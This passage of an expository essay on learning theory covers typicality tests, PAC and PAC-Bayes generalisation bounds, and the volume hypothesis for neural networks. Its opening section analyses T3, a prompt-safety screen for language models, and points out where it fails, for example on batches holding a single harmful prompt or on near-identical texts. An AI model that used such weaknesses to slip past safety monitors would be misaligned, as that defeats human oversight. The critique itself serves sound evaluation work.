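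Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use a coarser description to screen prompts for language models. Their system, T3, learns only from safe prompts, about 40,000 of them. It uses three existing language encoders, each of which converts a prompt into a vector and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. For each encoder, T3 calculates four measures of how the prompt's vector lies among its neighbours. Two of these compare the prompt only with the safe prompts, and the other two also depend on the other prompts in the same test batch. T3 then fits a statistical model to these twelve numbers for safe prompts and flags new prompts that have a low likelihood under the model.

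The last step is close to the old method of flagging inputs with low density, and does not use Shannon's typical set. This is less of a problem than it was for images, because typical inputs differ much less from the most probable ones when each input has twelve numbers instead of thousands.

On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, both versions of T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.99. But the safe examples were mostly instructions and questions for an AI assistant, so T3 may partly have learned to distinguish posts from instructions. A fairer test would include harmless posts. T3 also scored well on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests (0.97 and 0.96). On BeaverTails it scored only 0.73 and 0.61, while DuoGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples, scored 0.85.

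Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on 46 harmful requests that an attack method had disguised as students' questions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98. They report a false positive rate of 4.35% and define that rate as the share of safe prompts that T3 wrongly flags. But 4.35% is 2 out of 46, and no whole number of the 250 safe test prompts gives that percentage. The figure therefore seems to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 missed. Their claim that T3 reduces false alarms by up to 40 times may have the same problem.

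T3 also depends on the other prompts in the batch. In a comparison on four datasets, removing the two measures that use them raised the error rate reported by Ganguly and colleagues from below 2% to between 21% and 35%. If a batch contained only one harmful prompt, its nearest neighbours would be ordinary prompts, and those two measures would probably be less useful.

### Passing the test and failing anyway

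Suppose a program reads 1,000 tosses of the 90% coin and gives a wrong answer whenever the first four are all tails. Its error rate is 10⁻⁴, the same as the photograph program's. A sequence that starts with four tails contains about 104 tails on average instead of 100, so more than 99% of the failures lie in the typical set calculated above. Rejecting every atypical sequence would exclude about one input in a thousand but prevent very few errors. It would also exclude the all-heads sequence, which the program answers correctly.

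A typicality test compares an input with other inputs and does not measure what the model does with that input, so it reduces errors only if the model fails more often on atypical inputs than on typical ones. This may well be true when a model is given a completely new kind of image, but nobody can establish it from likelihoods alone.

A coarser description can leave out the detail that matters, so it doesn't remove the difficulty. Ganguly and colleagues tried to separate preferred responses from rejected ones in a dataset of pairs judged by human raters. The two responses sometimes differed by a single word, and their vectors were nearly identical. Neither T3 nor any other method did much better than guessing. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to offensive material in many of the preferred responses, and argue that T3 works when its safe examples really are safe. But even with perfect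 examples, T3 could not separate two texts with the same vectors, however differently a language model responded to them.

Larger batches do not help against someone who keeps sending the program the same photograph, one that it gets wrong. If that photograph's log-likelihood is about average, D stays close to zero however many copies the batch contains.

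## What a learning guarantee promises, and for which cases

A typicality test uses only inputs. To limit how often a model will be wrong, learning theory uses its training examples. The standard guarantee is that the learned model is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Like the guarantee for the mango shopper, it puts one typicality claim inside another. For all training samples outside a set of probability at most δ ("probably"), the model is right on all but at most a fraction ε of inputs ("approximately correct").

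### The bound for a finite class

Suppose an algorithm chooses from a finite class H of possible models, called hypotheses, and one of them is never wrong. The algorithm sees m independent examples and returns any hypothesis that fits them all. At least one always does, because the hypothesis that is never wrong fits every sample.

Call a hypothesis bad if its generalisation error is greater than ε. A bad hypothesis is right on a random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses. By the union bound, the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). If none does, the algorithm must return a hypothesis with an error of at most ε. Requiring |H|e^(−εm) to be at most δ and solving for m gives

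m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If a class has 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, so that a hundred yes-or-no choices pick one out, then ln|H| is about 69.3. With δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. An error of at most 1% then requires about 7,400 examples, and an error of at most one in a million requires about 74 million.

Increasing confidence requires comparatively few extra examples. With ε at 1%, reducing δ from 0.01 to one in a million adds only about 920. Most of the 7,400 examples are needed because the algorithm chooses its hypothesis after seeing the data. If we had picked a single hypothesis in advance and it fitted every example, about 460 would have been enough.

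### What the guarantee leaves open

Suppose a forager uses 7,400 random local mushrooms to train a program that separates edible from poisonous ones, and the guarantee holds with ε at 1%. The program then misclassifies at most 1% of local mushrooms, but she can't tell from the guarantee which ones. If death caps make up less than 1% of local mushrooms, the program could call every death cap edible and still meet the guarantee.

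The guarantee also counts every error equally, whether the forager discards a chanterelle or is poisoned. It applies only to the distribution the examples came from. If the forager moves somewhere with 20 times as many death caps, the density-ratio bound allows an error rate of up to 20%.

She also can't tell from the guarantee whether her sample was one of the unlucky ones, because the 99% describes all the samples she might have collected, and she has only one of them.

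### Every hypothesis at once

Often no hypothesis in the class is perfect. The algorithm then returns one with few training errors, and we need to know that its training error is close to its generalisation error. Hoeffding's inequality shows this for a hypothesis fixed in advance, but the algorithm picks its hypothesis after seeing the sample. The usual remedy is to prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two errors are close for every hypothesis in the class at once. This is called uniform convergence. For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that no hypothesis has a gap larger than

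√((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

For the class of 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, a gap of at most 1% now requires about 373,000 examples, 50 times as many as when one hypothesis was perfect.

For an infinite class, theorists replace |H| with a measure of how many ways the class can label a sample. One such measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is three. Theisen (2023), in *Beyond Worst-Case Generalization in Modern Machine Learning*, explains that the VC dimension of common neural networks is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the bound on the gap grows roughly as the square root of the ratio of weights to examples.

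He trained an image network with about 17 million weights on 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. The square root of the ratio of weights to photographs gives a bound of about 18. Because an error rate cannot exceed 1, this bound would be true of any model, and such bounds are called vacuous. Yet the network's error on new photographs stayed stable, and even kept falling, after its training error had reached zero.

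Zhang and colleagues had already shown that a large network can fit randomly labelled data. The class therefore contains hypotheses that fit a sample perfectly but don't generalize, so a guarantee covering the whole class is too weak to be useful. Theorists responded by restricting the class to networks that training is likely to reach, for example those whose weights stay close to their initial values.

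Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested some of these restricted bounds on five-layer networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds rose by a factor of nearly 5 because training on more data moved the weights further. They updated the weights after every image, and the problem was less severe when each update used a larger batch.

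They also prove that in some cases no restriction of the class can help. In their main example, each input has a few coordinates that indicate its label and a great many that are noise. The algorithm learns a linear classifier by multiplying each training input by its label, +1 or −1, and adding up the results, so the noise in the sample becomes part of the weights.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's set-up, with 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates in each, the informative coordinates contribute 4 towards the right answer on any input. On a new input, the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier is wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 new inputs. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 in the right direction, because the same noise is in the weights. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, it contributes about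 −32, and the classifier gets all 1,000 wrong.

The reversed sample was as likely to be drawn as the original. A proof of uniform convergence can exclude a share δ of samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every hypothesis. Here each classifier has a different sample that it gets badly wrong, and together these samples make up far more than a share δ. (The same problem arose earlier with ten thousand networks that were each wrong on a different input.) Even if the class contains only classifiers that the algorithm returns, all with errors below ε, the best possible uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε.

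They found a similar effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units that had learned to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. When they moved all the training points to the other sphere and switched their labels, the network got every one wrong, although it did well on new random points.

This result limits what one method of proof can show and doesn't imply that the classifiers will do badly. It applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training error and generalisation error in both directions. A guarantee only needs to limit how far the generalisation error can exceed the training error, but Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make the existing methods one-sided. Their result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Later work has obtained sharp bounds for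 some linear models by proving convergence only for the hypotheses that fit the data.

In the linear example, deleting the noise weights would leave a classifier with very few weights, a low error and a useful bound. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that real networks also combine a simple overall pattern with many tiny irregularities specific to the training sample. If so, it should be easier to prove a guarantee for a simplified copy of a network than for the network itself.

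### The best bounds for large models

The most successful bounds do use simplified copies. We first choose a way of writing each hypothesis h as a string of L(h) bits, so that no string is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−L(h)) then add up to at most 1. Instead of dividing the failure probability δ equally among the hypotheses, we give each one a share of δ · 2^(−L(h)). If the loss lies between 0 and Δ, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis has an average loss on new inputs of at most

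training loss + Δ√((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where n is the number of training examples. The number of weights no longer appears. A network with billions of weights can have a good bound if a short string describes it, as long as we chose the code before seeing the data.

This is a simple case of a PAC-Bayes bound, which depends on how much probability we gave the learned model, or a distribution over models, before training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) credits Dziugaite and Roy with the first such successes for neural networks, in 2017. It also cites a 2022 method that gave an error rate of 40.9% for a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Most of these guarantees apply to a compressed or randomised version of the network.

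For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, compared with 17.97 bits for random guessing. A model that chose evenly among about 12,400 tokens would have a loss of 13.60 bits, so the bound is too loose to describe how well Gemma-2B predicts text.

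*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best guarantees so far for models with billions of weights. The method trains a student model on text that the student generates itself. At each step the student generates many batches of text, and a teacher model trained on real data selects one. Anyone who knows the student's starting weights and random seed can regenerate the batches, so the code for the student only has to record which one the teacher selected. This takes few bits when the student and teacher nearly agree.

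The code needs roughly one bit per weight for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, whereas the previous best bounds, from 2025, used four. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the main terms of Qiu and colleagues' bound add at least 0.9 bits per token to the training loss if the code uses one bit per weight, and at least 2.9 if it uses four. The new bound also improves as models grow, because the code needs fewer bits per weight. But it covers only the student, and it limits the average loss on text from the same source as the training data.

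Researchers have extended these methods to later stages of training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models that learn from automatically checked answers, and encodes only the change from the pre-trained model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers models that grade other models' answers, and its bound needs no held-out data.

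*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives PAC-Bayes bounds of 0.918 to 0.822 for fine-tuned Llama-2 models, on a scale where 1 is vacuous, and calls the fine-tuning "certified safe" whenever the bound is below 1. That label reads too much into the result, because a bound of 0.822 still allows an average loss of 82% of the maximum. Testing the finished model usually gives a far more precise estimate. If it answers 10,000 new random questions, Hoeffding's inequality puts its error rate within about 1.6 percentage points of the observed rate with 99% confidence. PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful for explaining why training generalises at all.

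### Worst, average and typical students

Statistical physicists instead asked how well a typical hypothesis that fits the data performs. Their standard example is a perceptron that learns from a teacher. A perceptron is a single neuron that outputs yes if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. The teacher, a perceptron with fixed weights, labels random Gaussian inputs, and a student perceptron has to find weights that reproduce all the labels.

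Only the direction of the weights affects a student's answers. The student is wrong when an input falls between its dividing plane and the teacher's, so its error rate is the angle between the two weight vectors divided by 180 degrees. The possible directions form a sphere, and the students that fit every example fill a region of it.

Worst-case analysis studies the largest error of any student in that region, often for any teacher and any input distribution. Average-case analysis averages the error over samples and students. Typical-case analysis studies the error that nearly every student in the region has, for nearly every sample.

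With half as many examples as weights, a typical student that fits all the examples is wrong on about 41% of new inputs, but some students that fit them are wrong on about 75%. We can build one by taking the part of the teacher's weight vector that is perpendicular to every training input, reversing it, and adding a tiny multiple of the teacher's whole vector. The reversed part has no effect on the training inputs, so the tiny addition is enough to get them all right. On most new inputs, the reversed part outweighs the tiny addition.

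For very large perceptrons, the next table compares the typical error of a student chosen at random from the region to a standard VC bound on the worst error.

| Examples per weight | Typical error | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | vacuous |
| 10 | 6% | vacuous |
| 100 | 0.6% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 2.5% |

With α examples per weight, the typical error is close to 0.625/α when α is large. The worst-case bound falls roughly as (ln α)/α, with a larger constant, and is vacuous until α reaches about 12. But the bound holds for every student that fits the data and every input distribution, whereas the typical curve assumes Gaussian inputs and a random student.

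To find the typical error, physicists calculate the size of the region of students that fit the examples. They can't simply average this size over samples, because the mean can be far larger than the typical value. Suppose each example leaves either 90% or 10% of the remaining region, with equal probability. On average it leaves half, so after 100 examples the mean size is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, of the original. But a typical sample has about 50 examples of each kind, which leaves about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. Nearly all of the mean comes from rare samples in which many more of the examples leave 90%.

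The logarithm of the size doesn't have this problem, because it is a sum with one term per example. Divided by the number of weights, it is self-averaging, meaning that in a large system nearly every sample gives nearly the same value, so the average describes the typical sample. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (Chen and El Alaoui, 2026) proves that, in two related models with few examples per weight, the probability that a sample gives a noticeably different value falls exponentially with the number of weights.

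### All the linear classifiers that fit the data

Theisen's thesis applies the typical-case approach to real images. The published version, *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime* (Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney, 2020), estimates the whole distribution of test errors among linear interpolators, the linear classifiers that fit every training example. The tasks include telling handwritten zeros from ones and shirts from trousers. Each image has 784 pixels, so a classifier has 784 weights, and there are infinitely many interpolators when there are fewer than 784 training images.

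In the experiments, every direction of the weights had equal measure, and an algorithm drew random directions from among those that fit the training data. For each training set, it drew 10,000 of these interpolators, which were then tested on 5,000 images. With 350 training images of digits, nearly all the interpolators classified at least 95% of new images correctly. For images of clothes, only about 60% of the interpolators reached 95% accuracy, but nearly all reached 92%.

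Theisen and coauthors also looked for bad interpolators. They added wrongly labelled points, built from the training images, to the training set and trained a classifier to fit all of it. The classifier still fitted the original images but was wrong on nearly every test image. They conclude that such classifiers exist but are so rare that nobody should expect to find one in practice.

The sampling alone supports a weaker claim. If none of 10,000 independent draws is bad, we can be 95% confident that the bad share is below about 0.03%. The stronger claim depends on the errors concentrating as the number of weights grows. Theisen and colleagues observed this concentration in simulated data and in a simple type of neural network, and conjectured that it occurs much more widely. Chen and El Alaoui have since proved that, in their two models with few examples per weight, all but an exponentially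 small share of interpolators have nearly the same error.

But that shared error can be high. In one of Chen and El Alaoui's models, the two classes are overlapping Gaussian clouds, and even the best possible classifier is wrong on 16% of inputs. With one example for every 20 weights, a typical interpolator is wrong on about 48%, hardly better than guessing. Averaging the training inputs, after flipping the signs of those in one class, gives an interpolator that is wrong on about 41%, though interpolators that good are exponentially rare.

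Chen and El Alaoui trace the disagreement to an assumption in the earlier paper's theory that holds only if the clouds move further apart as the number of weights grows. Zeros and ones are easy to tell apart, so we would expect most interpolators to do well on them. In a hard task, good classifiers can be very rare.

The choice of measure matters too. Theisen and colleagues expected other reasonable measures to give similar results, because they would agree with the uniform measure about which sets have measure zero. But measures that agree on this can still disagree about small sets, and training can heavily favour a set that is small under the uniform measure. In Chen and El Alaoui's simulations with 3,000 weights, gradient descent, the standard training method, found better classifiers than the typical interpolator at every sample size they tried.

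## Whether typical networks that fit the data generalise

Suppose an input is a list of 10 bits, each 0 or 1, and a rule answers yes or no to every such list. There are 1,024 inputs and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, called Boolean functions. If we know the right answers for 512 inputs, 2⁵¹² functions fit those answers, one for each way of answering the other 512.

If we count each of these functions once, a typical one does no better than chance on the unlabelled inputs. The number of functions that get exactly k of those inputs wrong is the number of ways to choose k things from 512, so errors are distributed like heads in 512 fair coin tosses. The average error is therefore 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. More than 99% of the functions are wrong on between 43% and 57% of the unlabelled inputs, and fewer than one in 10⁸⁰ are wrong on less than 10%. This holds whatever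 the correct labels are. More examples don't help, since a typical function that fits 1,000 inputs still does no better than chance on the remaining 24.

Most functions that fit the training data do badly on new inputs, but trained neural networks that fit it usually do far better. This may be because most weight settings that fit the data give good functions, or because most of them give bad functions and training finds the exceptions.

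### A measure over weights

Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same function. The measure of a function is the probability that randomly chosen weights produce it, and it varies enormously between functions.

Suppose a network has 10 binary inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and an output neuron that answers yes if its weighted sum plus a constant is positive. Every weight and constant is independently −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the 100 weights into the output neuron are all 0 and its constant is 1, the network answers yes to every combination of inputs, whatever its other 1,100 weights and constants are. This happens with probability 3⁻¹⁰¹, or about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁹. If we instead picked uniformly from all yes-or-no functions of the inputs, "always yes" would have probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁰⁹. Random weights therefore make "always yes" at least 10²⁶⁰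 times as likely.

This tendency towards simple functions is called simplicity bias. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, cite evidence that the probability that random weights produce a given function falls roughly exponentially with the length of the description it needs.

The bias depends on how the network is built. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights, calculated their outputs on a grid of inputs, and measured how complex the resulting functions were. Their measures included how rapidly the output varies across the grid and how well a standard algorithm compresses it. Virtually all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, at every depth and weight size they tried. With other activation functions, such as a sine, greater depth or larger weights made the results much more complex. Width made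 no difference. They also built a network with no preference for low frequencies, and the functions it computed with random weights looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train this network, but it was practically useless.

Choosing an architecture therefore means choosing a measure over functions. A measure that favours simple functions helps only when the right answers follow a simple rule. If all 2¹⁰²⁴ Boolean functions were equally likely to be the right one, the unlabelled answers would be like independent coin tosses, and no method would get more than half of them right on average. Teney and colleagues find that architectures biased towards complexity can generalise better on some tasks where the usual bias towards simplicity is unsuitable.

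### The volume hypothesis

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, proposed that simplicity bias of this kind might be enough to explain why networks generalise. Their volume hypothesis is that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more volume than those that do not. Gradient descent would then find networks that generalise well because nearly all the networks it could find do so.

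They hypothesised only that settings which fit the training data but generalise poorly are rare. They knew that some exist, and in one demonstration they trained small networks to fit 11 training examples while failing on five test examples.

The most direct test is a procedure called guess and check, which doesn't use gradient descent. We draw all the weights at random, and redraw them until the network fits every training example. This network is a random draw from all the weight settings that fit, so it should have the properties typical of them.

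Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. If a random network has an even chance of matching each label, independently of the others, it takes about 65,000 guesses on average to fit 16 examples, more than four billion to fit 32, and about 10³⁰ to fit 100. Larger samples require either a theorem or a more efficient way of measuring volume.

Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, not as a rival explanation. Whether a weight setting generalises depends on the right answers to new inputs as well as on the network and the training data. If we keep the training data but reverse the right answer to every new input, the same settings still fit the training data, but the ones that were right on new inputs are now wrong.

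### A bound for narrow teachers

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove a version of the volume hypothesis under strong assumptions. They assume that a teacher network with few neurons produces all the labels without mistakes. The student network has the same number of layers but can be much wider. Each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, including zero.

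Let p be the probability that random weights make the student agree with the teacher on new inputs with probability 1. Such a student fits any training sample, so guess and check needs at most 1/p guesses on average. We can imagine making all the guesses before seeing the data. Guess and check then picks a network from a list of about 1/p candidates, and the bound for a finite class from the previous section applies, with ln(1/p) in place of ln|H|. The length of the list depends slightly on the sample, which adds a small correction. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that a random fitting network has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the guesses, if the number of examples exceeds

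(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

The remaining step is to show that p isn't too small. A student with one hidden layer matches the teacher if a few of its hidden neurons have the teacher's weights and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other neurons can be anything. With d inputs, k hidden neurons in the teacher and m in the student, this fixes only dk + m weights, so p is at least Q^(−(dk + m)).

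Suppose the inputs have 30 bits, the teacher has 3 hidden neurons, the student has 100, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1. The student has 3,100 weights, but only 190 of them have to take particular values for it to match the teacher, so ln(1/p) is at most about 209. With δ at 0.05, about 22,000 examples are enough for an error below 1%. Applying the finite-class bound to all 3³¹⁰⁰ students would require about 341,000. A typical *function* that fits 22,000 examples would do no better than chance on the other inputs, of which there are about a billion.

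Buzaglo and colleagues also bound the volume of bad networks for a single training sample. In the same case, for at least 99.8% of samples of 25,000 examples, networks with an error of 1% or more make up at most 0.2% of those that fit. With 50,000 examples, they make up at most about 2 × 10⁻²¹ of those that fit, for all but at most about 2 × 10⁻²¹ of samples.

A student with 1,000 hidden neurons instead of 100 would need about 121,000 examples for a 1% error, up from 22,000. Width matters more in deeper networks, where turning off a neuron can require setting many outgoing weights to zero. Width matters less if each neuron has a scale factor, as in many practical networks, because setting that factor alone to zero turns off the neuron.

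The weakest assumption is that the teacher is narrow. No known network labels real photographs without error, so nobody knows how wide a perfect teacher would have to be. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, the bound would match an error of 30% on the ImageNet photographs if a teacher with about 241,000 weights existed. They cannot check whether such a teacher exists, because training might fail to find it even if it does.

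They also treat networks with one hidden layer whose weights can be any real number. Here they assume that the training inputs keep a minimum angle from the planes at which the teacher's neurons change their response, and that the teacher's output has a margin. For Gaussian inputs, they found margins close to the limits of numerical precision, so the resulting bound was no better than the one for rounded weights.

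### When some labels are wrong

A network that fits every example also has to fit any mistakes in the labels. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, study random fitting networks when a share η of the labels are wrong, in the training sample and afterwards. If the mistakes are independent of the inputs, the expected error on new labels approaches

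2η(1 − η).

With 10% of labels wrong, this is 18%, whereas the teacher would disagree with only 10% of the new labels. We would expect this formula if the student disagreed with the teacher on a share η of new inputs and, independently, a share η of the new labels were wrong. The student's answer differs from the label when exactly one of these happens. So the student is wrong about 10% of the time even against the correct labels. In this result, more data does not reduce the error below that level.

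The proof again estimates how often random weights fit the data. One part of the student copies the teacher, another records which training labels are wrong, and two final layers reverse the teacher's answer on those examples. With N examples, the record takes about N·H(η) bits, where H(η) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability η. For η = 10%, that is 0.469 bits per example, as for the 90% coin. Harel and colleagues show that a network with about N·H(η) one-bit weights can hold the record. This gives a lower bound on the probability of fitting the sample and limits how much the chosen network can depend on the sample.

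Mistakes often depend on the input, as when annotators confuse two breeds of dog. For mistakes of any kind, the bound on the expected error approaches 1 − 2^(−H(η)), or about 28% when 10% of the labels are wrong.

These networks are less realistic than those of Buzaglo and colleagues. Their inputs and weights are all 0 or 1, and each neuron either fires or does not. They need at least 16 layers, with layers wider than N^(3/4), or about 32,000 neurons when N is a million. The sample must be large compared with the square of the number of input bits, but small enough that the same input rarely appears twice. Harel and colleagues accept that the required depth and width might be impractical for real datasets.

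### When every answer is exact

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) prove in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* that a random interpolator has zero generalisation error with probability 1 once the number of training examples exceeds a certain threshold.

Their labels are real numbers. A small example is a student that calculates y = a·b·x, with weights a and b, and a teacher that calculates y = 2x. The correct settings are those with ab = 2, which form a curve, so they have dimension 1 inside a two-dimensional space of weights. In general, let D be the number of weights and D₀ the dimension of the set of correct settings. Each example gives an equation that the weights must satisfy, and removes at least one dimension from the set of *wrong* settings that still fit. After n examples, that set has a dimension of at most D − n. Once this is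 less than D₀, the wrong settings have measure zero among those that fit, just as a point has no length on a curve. The number of examples needed is therefore at most

D − D₀ + 1.

For the small example this gives two, though one would be enough. If a student with 30 real-valued inputs and 100 hidden neurons learns from a teacher with three hidden neurons, 195 examples are enough, although the student has 3,201 weights, counting constants. For deep *linear* networks, whose neurons only add and multiply by weights, the number of examples needed depends on the size of the teacher but not of the student.

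The theorem requires noiseless answers, inputs from a continuous distribution, and a student that can reproduce the teacher exactly. Both networks must also be real-analytic, as in the theorem about prompts. This excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero. The result depends mainly on the answers being exact numbers. A yes-or-no answer usually rules out part of the set of students that fit the data without reducing the set's dimension, which is why the typical perceptron's error in the previous section falls towards zero without reaching it.

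In practice, no training method finds a perfect fit to real-valued labels. Yoshida and colleagues therefore also consider networks whose weights lie within a small distance r of a perfect fit. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance r changes no output by more than qr. With enough examples, the average loss is then at most (qr)², except with a probability proportional to r. But a small training loss doesn't guarantee that the weights are close to a perfect fit, and q could be very large for a deep network.

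They tested the prediction on deep linear networks by guess and check, sampling random networks until they had 1,000 with a training loss below 0.01 for each sample size. The test losses were consistent with the bound. They also tried LeNet, a small image classifier, on handwritten digits, but guess and check was too slow, so they trained 2,000 networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. This is weaker evidence about random networks that fit the data, because gradient descent may favour unusual ones. A search method that doesn't use gradients gave largely consistent results.

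### Guess and check on sixteen images

Chiang and colleagues compared networks from guess and check with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each update from a small batch of examples. The two had similar test accuracy when the training sets were very small. This result was the main experimental support for the volume hypothesis.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similarity to the starting weights used in training. They produced 2,000 trained LeNets and 2,000 random ones, all fitting the same 16 images of zeros and sevens. When training started from weights between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' work, the trained networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and the random ones 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, training reached 96.3%.

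Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny once a network classifies the examples correctly, and training nearly stops. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number doesn't change a ReLU network's classifications, so guess and check gave about the same results at every scale.

In another test, Peleg and Hein trained random networks that already fitted the data, and almost all of them generalised better afterwards. The random networks had been typical of those that fit, and gradient descent moved them to less typical ones.

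Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks, using up to 32 images of digits or 24 colour photographs. Wider networks generalised better after training, but width hardly changed the accuracy of random networks that fit the data or the probability that random weights fit it. The benefit of width therefore came from gradient descent. Deeper networks generalised worse under guess and check, and the same or worse after training, so the architecture was responsible for the effect of depth. They do not claim that depth is harmful with more data.

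These results are consistent with the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues. With δ at 0.05, the term 3 ln(2/δ) is about 11, so with 16 examples the theorem would allow an error of 69% even for the simplest possible teacher. But the results show that typical networks that fit the data can generalise well above chance and still do much worse than trained ones.

### Larger samples

Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics, to study samples that guess and check could never fit. It estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1.

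The algorithm takes a random walk through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate g of the number of settings with each pair of accuracies. A step from a pair with estimate g to one with estimate g′ goes ahead with probability g/g′, or always if g′ is smaller, so the walk is more likely to move to pairs that seem rare. Each visit raises the estimate for the current pair by a factor that shrinks during the run. When the walk visits all the pairs about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers. The longest run took 645 hours.

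The number of settings that fitted every training image peaked at one test accuracy and fell steeply on either side, so a typical fitting network has that accuracy. The table compares this accuracy with the average accuracy after training, for the smallest of the three architectures. The tasks have ten classes, so guessing would score 10%.

| Images | Training examples | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
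|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothes | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothes | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothes | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. When the training set grew from 30 to 300 examples, the advantage shrank in all twelve comparisons (three architectures, two datasets and two versions of gradient descent). From 300 to 600, it shrank in eight and grew slightly or moderately in four.

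The trend also depends on how we measure the advantage of gradient descent. For the digits in the table, the accuracy gap between a typical fitting network and one trained by ordinary gradient descent fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5. But the typical network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. For clothes, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So the results support a shrinking gap in accuracy, but they don't show that the two methods will reach equally low error rates.

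Pakman and colleagues wanted to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with simulations by Yang and colleagues, who used larger samples and often found that typical networks with a low training loss did at least as well as trained ones. Sample size could plausibly explain the difference, but so could the kinds of weights and the methods of estimating volume, which also differed between the studies.

The effects of network size are even less settled. In the experiments of Pakman and colleagues, typical fitting networks improved with width, and depth had mixed effects. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network that represents one matrix as a product of others, and its results are almost the opposite of Peleg and Hein's. It proves that in this model guess and check generalises worse as width increases, and does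 worse than gradient descent, but improves with depth.

The experiments support a modest version of the volume hypothesis. Random weights that fit a few hundred images typically classify new ones far better than a random function would, so the measure over weights explains part of why networks generalise. But in every comparison that Pakman and colleagues report, trained networks were more accurate on average than typical networks that fit the same data. The largest of these networks had 152,000 weights and was fitted to 600 images, and nobody has measured the corresponding volumes for a model with billions of weights.

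### Low error and rare failures

Even where the volume hypothesis is true, a network with a low average error can still fail on rare inputs, as in the example of the forager and the death caps. In the example with 30-bit inputs, a network can be wrong on every input that starts with twenty 1s and still have an error far below the 1% limit, because only about one input in a million starts that way.

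The training data may not rule out a network that fails on every input starting with twenty 1s. A sample of 50,000 examples has about a 95% chance of containing no such input, and in that case the network can fit the sample as well as any other. Guaranteeing an error below one in a million with the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues would take about 220 million examples.

Simplicity bias might still make that particular failure uncommon, since a rule with an exception usually takes more weights to specify than the same rule without one. But there are so many possible exceptions that most networks that fit the data could have at least one.

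The theorem of Yoshida and colleagues does exclude rare failures, because its correct settings agree with the teacher on every input. This requires a teacher that gives exact numerical answers and a student that can match them perfectly. When some labels are wrong, a typical network that fits the data errs on about the same proportion of inputs, so with one label in a thousand wrong it would fail on about one input in a thousand.

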